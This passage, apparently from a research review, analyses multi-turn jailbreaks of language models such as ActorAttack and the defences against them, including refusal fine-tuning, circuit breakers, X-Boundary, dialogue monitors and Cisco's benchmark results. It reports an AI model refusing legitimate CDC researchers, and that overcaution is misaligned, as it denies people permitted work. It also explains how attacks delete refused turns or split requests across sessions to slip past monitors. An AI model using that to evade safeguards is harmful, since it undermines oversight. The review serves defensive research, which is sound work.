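| Rephrasing the user's messages | 54.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
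| Adding a protective text to the prompt | 54.0% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning on multi-turn refusals | 32.0% | – | – |
| Circuit breakers, single-turn data | 28.0% | – | – |
| Circuit breakers, multi-turn data | 16.5% | – | – |

In the rephrasing defence, a language model paraphrases each message before the victim reads it. The other defence uses protective text, found by an automated search for wording that makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests. Ren and colleagues argue that both defences help only partly, because the attack's questions are natural and contain no fragile wording to disrupt. This explanation fits GPT-4o, where rephrasing lowered the attack's success rate by 4.5 points, but fits GPT-3.5 badly, where the drop was 28.5 points.

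### Fine-tuning with a refusal at the first harmful turn

Ren and colleagues used ActorAttack to produce data for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They ran the attack on 600 harmful requests, filtered to avoid overlap with HarmBench. The open model WizardLM-2 wrote the questions and a DeepSeek model answered them. A judge model then found the first harmful reply in each conversation, and the researchers inserted a refusal at that point.

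In a training example, the refusal replaces the first harmful answer. Suppose a customer asks the bookshop's assistant five questions about the stage version of *The Heron Lamp*, and the fourth answer is the first to reveal the killer. The training example keeps the first three answers and replaces the fourth with a refusal. If the refusal came at the first question, the assistant would learn to refuse harmless questions about the play. If it came only at the fifth, the example would still include the answer that reveals the killer.

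Let $k$ be the first harmful turn and $r^*$ the refusal. For that turn, training lowers

$$-\log p(r^* \mid q_1, r_1, \ldots, q_{k-1}, r_{k-1}, q_k; \phi)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the victim's parameters, as before. A lower value means that the model is more likely to refuse at this point in this conversation. Ren and colleagues mixed 1,680 safety examples with about twice as many ordinary conversations, so that the model would also keep practising helpful answers. The attack's success rate fell from 78.0% to 32.0%.

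### Circuit breakers

In 2024, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers, a training method that changes a model's internal states while it processes harmful content, so that it can't continue coherently. Fine-tuning on refusals, by contrast, teaches a model what to write after a given conversation.

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. Let $h_0(x)$ be the original model's internal state for a text $x$, and $h(x)$ the state of the model in training. With a harmful text $x_h$ and a harmless one $x_s$, training lowers

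$$a \cdot \max\big(0, \cos(h_0(x_h), h(x_h))\big) + b \cdot \lVert h_0(x_s) - h(x_s) \rVert$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the balance between the two parts. The part with the cosine pushes the states for harmful text away from their original direction until they are at right angles to it. The other part keeps the states for harmless text where they were. When the trained model starts to write something harmful, its output tends to break off or turn into nonsense.

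ActorAttack disguises its questions, but a successful answer must still contain the forbidden content. Circuit breakers can respond to that content however the questions are worded, which is probably why circuit breakers trained only on single-turn data still cut the attack's success rate to 28.0%.

The result shows that the training gap can't be the whole problem. Circuit breakers fixed most of it by training on direct questions in a different way, lowering the rate by 50 points without any actor conversations in their training data. Coverage of indirect questions does matter, since switching to multi-turn data lowered the rate by a further 11.5 points, which is more than chance would easily produce with 200 requests.

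With the same multi-turn examples, circuit breakers reduced the attack success rate to 16.5%, while fine-tuning reduced it only to 32.0%. Ren and colleagues describe the circuit-breaker model as more robust against multi-turn attacks. But these figures cover only ActorAttack, which generated the training data, so Crescendo or X-Teaming might still succeed.

### The cost in usefulness

Ren and colleagues measured what fine-tuning did to the model's other abilities, using 500 safety examples in one version and all 1,680 in another.

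| Llama 3 8B | ActorAttack success | School maths (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 77.9% | 58.5% | 66.5% | 6.6 |
| 500 examples | 34% | 75.5% | 55.5% | 66.8% | 6.1 |
| 1,680 examples | 32% | 73.3% | 52.4% | 66.9% | 6.0 |

Nearly all of the protection came from the first 500 examples. Adding the other 1,180 lowered the attack's success rate by 2 points, or about four requests, which could be chance, while the maths score fell by another 2.2 points. On these figures, a developer would do better to stop at 500 or look for more varied examples.

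HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the fall from 58.5% to 52.4% amounts to ten problems and might not recur in another training run. The maths result is harder to dismiss, because GSM8K has 1,319 problems and the model solved 61 fewer of them.

Ren and colleagues attribute these losses to the safety training. But about two thirds of the fine-tuning data were ordinary conversations, and training on those alone could have made the model worse at maths. Ren and colleagues could test this by fine-tuning another copy of the model on only the ordinary conversations.

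None of the four tests measures unnecessary refusals, the most obvious risk of this defence. A model that has learned to refuse partway through conversations about notorious people might also refuse a history student. Testing for this would require harmless conversations about the same actors, including some that come close to the forbidden subject without requesting anything harmful. Ren and colleagues also give usefulness scores only for ordinary fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether circuit breakers, which gave stronger protection, reduced usefulness more or less than fine-tuning did.

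### X-Boundary and the steering of dialogue

Xiaoya Lu and colleagues introduced X-Boundary in 2025 to reduce this drawback. Three of its five designers also worked on ActorAttack. The method trains a model to keep its internal states for harmful requests well apart from its states for harmless requests that resemble them. Disrupting the states for harmful requests should then do less damage to the others.

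Hanjiang Hu, Alexander Robey and Changliu Liu proposed a different defence the same year, based on control theory, the branch of engineering used to keep machines such as aircraft within safe limits. They treat a conversation as a system whose state changes with every message. A small network estimates that state and filters out any message that would move the conversation across a learned boundary into harmful states. Because the network is separate from the language model, developers can also use it with closed models.

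Song and colleagues tested both defences with their own collection of multi-turn attacks, which don't use ActorAttack's method. Each attack had one attempt.

| Victim | No defence | X-Boundary | Dialogue steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.1% | 18.1% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 71.0% | – | 19.4% |

X-Boundary requires changing the model itself, so Song and colleagues couldn't apply it to GPT-4.1-mini. Where they could apply a defence, it prevented 61% to 73% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

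These effects are large, but the test was fairly easy for the defences. The attacks were scripted, so they could not adapt to refusals. Song and colleagues had also selected many of the scripts because they worked on undefended open models, including one from the Llama 3 family, and almost any change to such a model would make some of them fail. This selection matters less for GPT-4.1-mini, which was not used to choose the scripts.

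Repeated attempts could also undo much of the gain from a defence. In Song and colleagues' main experiment, the attack success rate on undefended Llama 3.1 8B rose from 68.2% with one attempt to 93.8% with ten. If a single attempt on a defended model succeeds 18.1% of the time, at least one of five attempts would succeed 63% of the time, assuming that attempts are independent and requests are equally difficult. The real figure would probably be lower, but the published defence results cover only single attempts.

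The defences protected some subjects better than others. With them in place, attacks still succeeded most often at drawing out risky medical, legal or financial advice, adult content and harmful speech. They succeeded least often with weapons, fraud and computer intrusion, though intrusion had been one of the most vulnerable categories before. A developer who worries mainly about severe harm might be content with that pattern.

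Song and colleagues report no usefulness scores for either defence. A filter that blocked every sensitive question would score very well in their table, so the results can't show whether X-Boundary achieves its main aim.

### How much of a conversation a monitor has to see

Developers can also monitor a model's conversations without changing the model. Li and colleagues distinguish three types of monitor by how much they observe. A turn-level monitor inspects the current message or reply, with at most a little of the surrounding text. A session-level monitor reads the whole conversation. A cross-session monitor links several conversations, or several branches of the same one, and analyses them together.

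Li and colleagues generally place attacks like ActorAttack at the session level, although one row of their classification lists ActorAttack at the turn level. Session level is clearly right for the user's side of the conversation, because each question is harmless by itself.

The victim's replies are easier to catch individually, because a successful attack has to end with the forbidden content. Ren and colleagues provide some evidence on this. To check their judge, they had ten people assess the outcome of each attack and took the majority decision. The table shows how many attacks were judged successful by the people and by two automatic classifiers that a developer might use as filters.

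| Victim | People | Llama Guard 2 | OpenAI's moderation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 60% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 58% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 56% | 96% |

Even if Llama Guard 2 was right every time it flagged an attack, it missed between 20% and 32% of the successes. For every model, OpenAI's tool flagged more attacks than people did. On Claude, it raised false alarms on at least 26% of all attacks, and those were replies to an attacker, not to ordinary users. Both classifiers are old and newer ones may do better, but a filter on single replies evidently offers some protection against this attack but isn't sufficient.

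A monitor that checks each session separately would miss a customer who asked about the publisher in one conversation and the stage cast in another, then combined the answers. It would have to link the two conversations to catch this.

When the victim model refuses a question, ActorAttack deletes that question from the conversation history and sends a reworded one. The victim then receives a history that contains no refusals. A monitor can detect the retry only if it keeps the abandoned branch of the conversation and links it to the new one.

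A monitor doesn't have to wait for a conversation to end. Li and colleagues suggest that it update its estimate of the risk after every turn and call for a review once the estimate crosses a threshold. It may not have long. When Ren and colleagues allowed ActorAttack only two questions per conversation, it still succeeded on 51.0% of requests against GPT-4o and 74.0% against Llama 3 70B, compared with 84.5% and 85.5% with five. (A cap on the length of conversations would therefore be a weak defence, and an annoying one.)

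The early replies may also give little warning. In one test by Li and colleagues of another attack on Llama 3, the replies' average harm score, on a scale of 1 to 5, stayed close to 1 for the first two steps, then jumped to 4.4 at the third.

Wider monitoring would raise many false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and flag 9,999 innocent conversations, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. The wrongly flagged users would include many students, journalists and novelists, who have good reasons to ask a series of questions about the people and organisations connected to a dangerous subject.

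Safeguards already block people with legitimate needs. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during an outbreak of hantavirus, which people catch from rodents.

How much privacy users lose depends on the monitor's scope. A session-level monitor reads a conversation that the provider's computers are already processing. A monitor that links sessions requires the provider to store conversations and tie them to an account or a person. A determined attacker can open a second account, so much of the loss of privacy would fall on people who aren't attacking anything. Li and colleagues ask researchers to assess monitors for accuracy, timeliness and stability. Researchers should also assess how monitors affect privacy, particularly when they link sessions.

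### Cisco's tests of closed models

The networking company Cisco ran the largest of the recent tests. In *Proprietary Problems*, published in May, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They tested each model with 2,006 single-turn prompts and an average of about 466 multi-turn attacks.

Multi-turn attack success rates ranged from 7.89% on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% on the most vulnerable model. Several well-known models had far higher multi-turn rates than single-turn rates.

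| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

By contrast, Amazon's three models had lower rates under multi-turn attack than under single-turn attack, and Nova Lite's was 34.74 points lower. A low single-turn rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will resist a persistent attacker. But the gap between the two rates doesn't measure the effect of extra turns alone, because the two sets of attacks also used different techniques. Rewriting the same requests for both formats would give a cleaner comparison.

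The most useful result for defence is that turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn attack success rate by 44.83 points in an otherwise identical test. X-Boundary had about as large an effect on Llama 3.1 8B, although the attacks were different. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, no public benchmark or model card that Conley and Chang reviewed showed this kind of variation between settings. A company that turned reasoning off to save money could lose much of the model's protection without knowing it.

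The 6,986 multi-turn attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model. Attacks within the same conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of attacks. It is large enough to distinguish 11% from 73%, but not to rank models that differ by a few percentage points.

Conley and Chang also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product would have, so the product could be safer than the figures suggest. A provider may still run its own safeguards behind the interface that outside testers use. If so, the results reflect both the model's training and those safeguards, and an outsider can't tell how much each contributes.

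In July 2026, Constantin, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Cisco researchers got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons. The article's headline gives success rates of up to 88%. That figure probably comes from Cisco's own report in May, where 88.30% was the highest rate for any model and covered many kinds of harm. It is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance of getting biological weapons information from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The reported result also doesn't show how much of the information was already in textbooks or how much would have helped anyone build a weapon.

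### Early successes in ADVERSA

*ADVERSA*, from March 2026, suggests that persistence may matter less than Cisco's figures imply. In its tests, an attacker model trained for the task pursued five harmful requests against each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, for up to ten rounds per conversation. The attacker succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three times in the first round and once in the second, when GPT-5.2 complied with a reworded version of a request it had just refused.

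In the other conversations, the victim models were consistently refusing by the later rounds. The opposite would happen if safety training gradually wore down over a conversation. This fits the earlier finding that sending more messages achieves little by itself.

However, the attacker's training may explain part of the pattern. The attacker was trained on single-turn examples, so it was probably better at writing opening messages than at building up a conversation. In longer preliminary runs, it gradually stopped pursuing its goal and began to thank the victim for its insights. Conversations also ended as soon as an attack succeeded, so the averages for later rounds include only conversations in which the victim had resisted until then.

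With 15 conversations, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. The attack succeeded twice against Claude and once against each of the other two models, too small a difference to show which is safest. Gemini also faced fewer attacks, because the attacker refused to write three of its messages to Gemini.

### Judges and actors in tests of newer models

Measured attack success rates for newer models also depend on which model judges the responses. Song and colleagues tried 880 new multi-turn attacks on GPT-5. Llama Guard classified 32.4% as successful, while GPT-4o-mini classified 54.9% as successful. For an older collection called CoSafe, the rates were 0.6% and 51.9%. Depending on the judge, a developer could report that GPT-5 resists nearly all CoSafe attacks or only about half of them.

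Few of these tests bear directly on ActorAttack. Help Net Security lists the main strategies in Cisco's May tests as role-play, ambiguous context, reframing after a refusal, splitting up information and Crescendo-style escalation. Some of these resemble parts of ActorAttack, but none starts from people and things linked to the subject, and neither did the attacker in ADVERSA. The best available figure for an actor attack on a fairly recent model is still the 25.8% that MT-JailBench measured on GPT-5, with restarts allowed and three judges in agreement.
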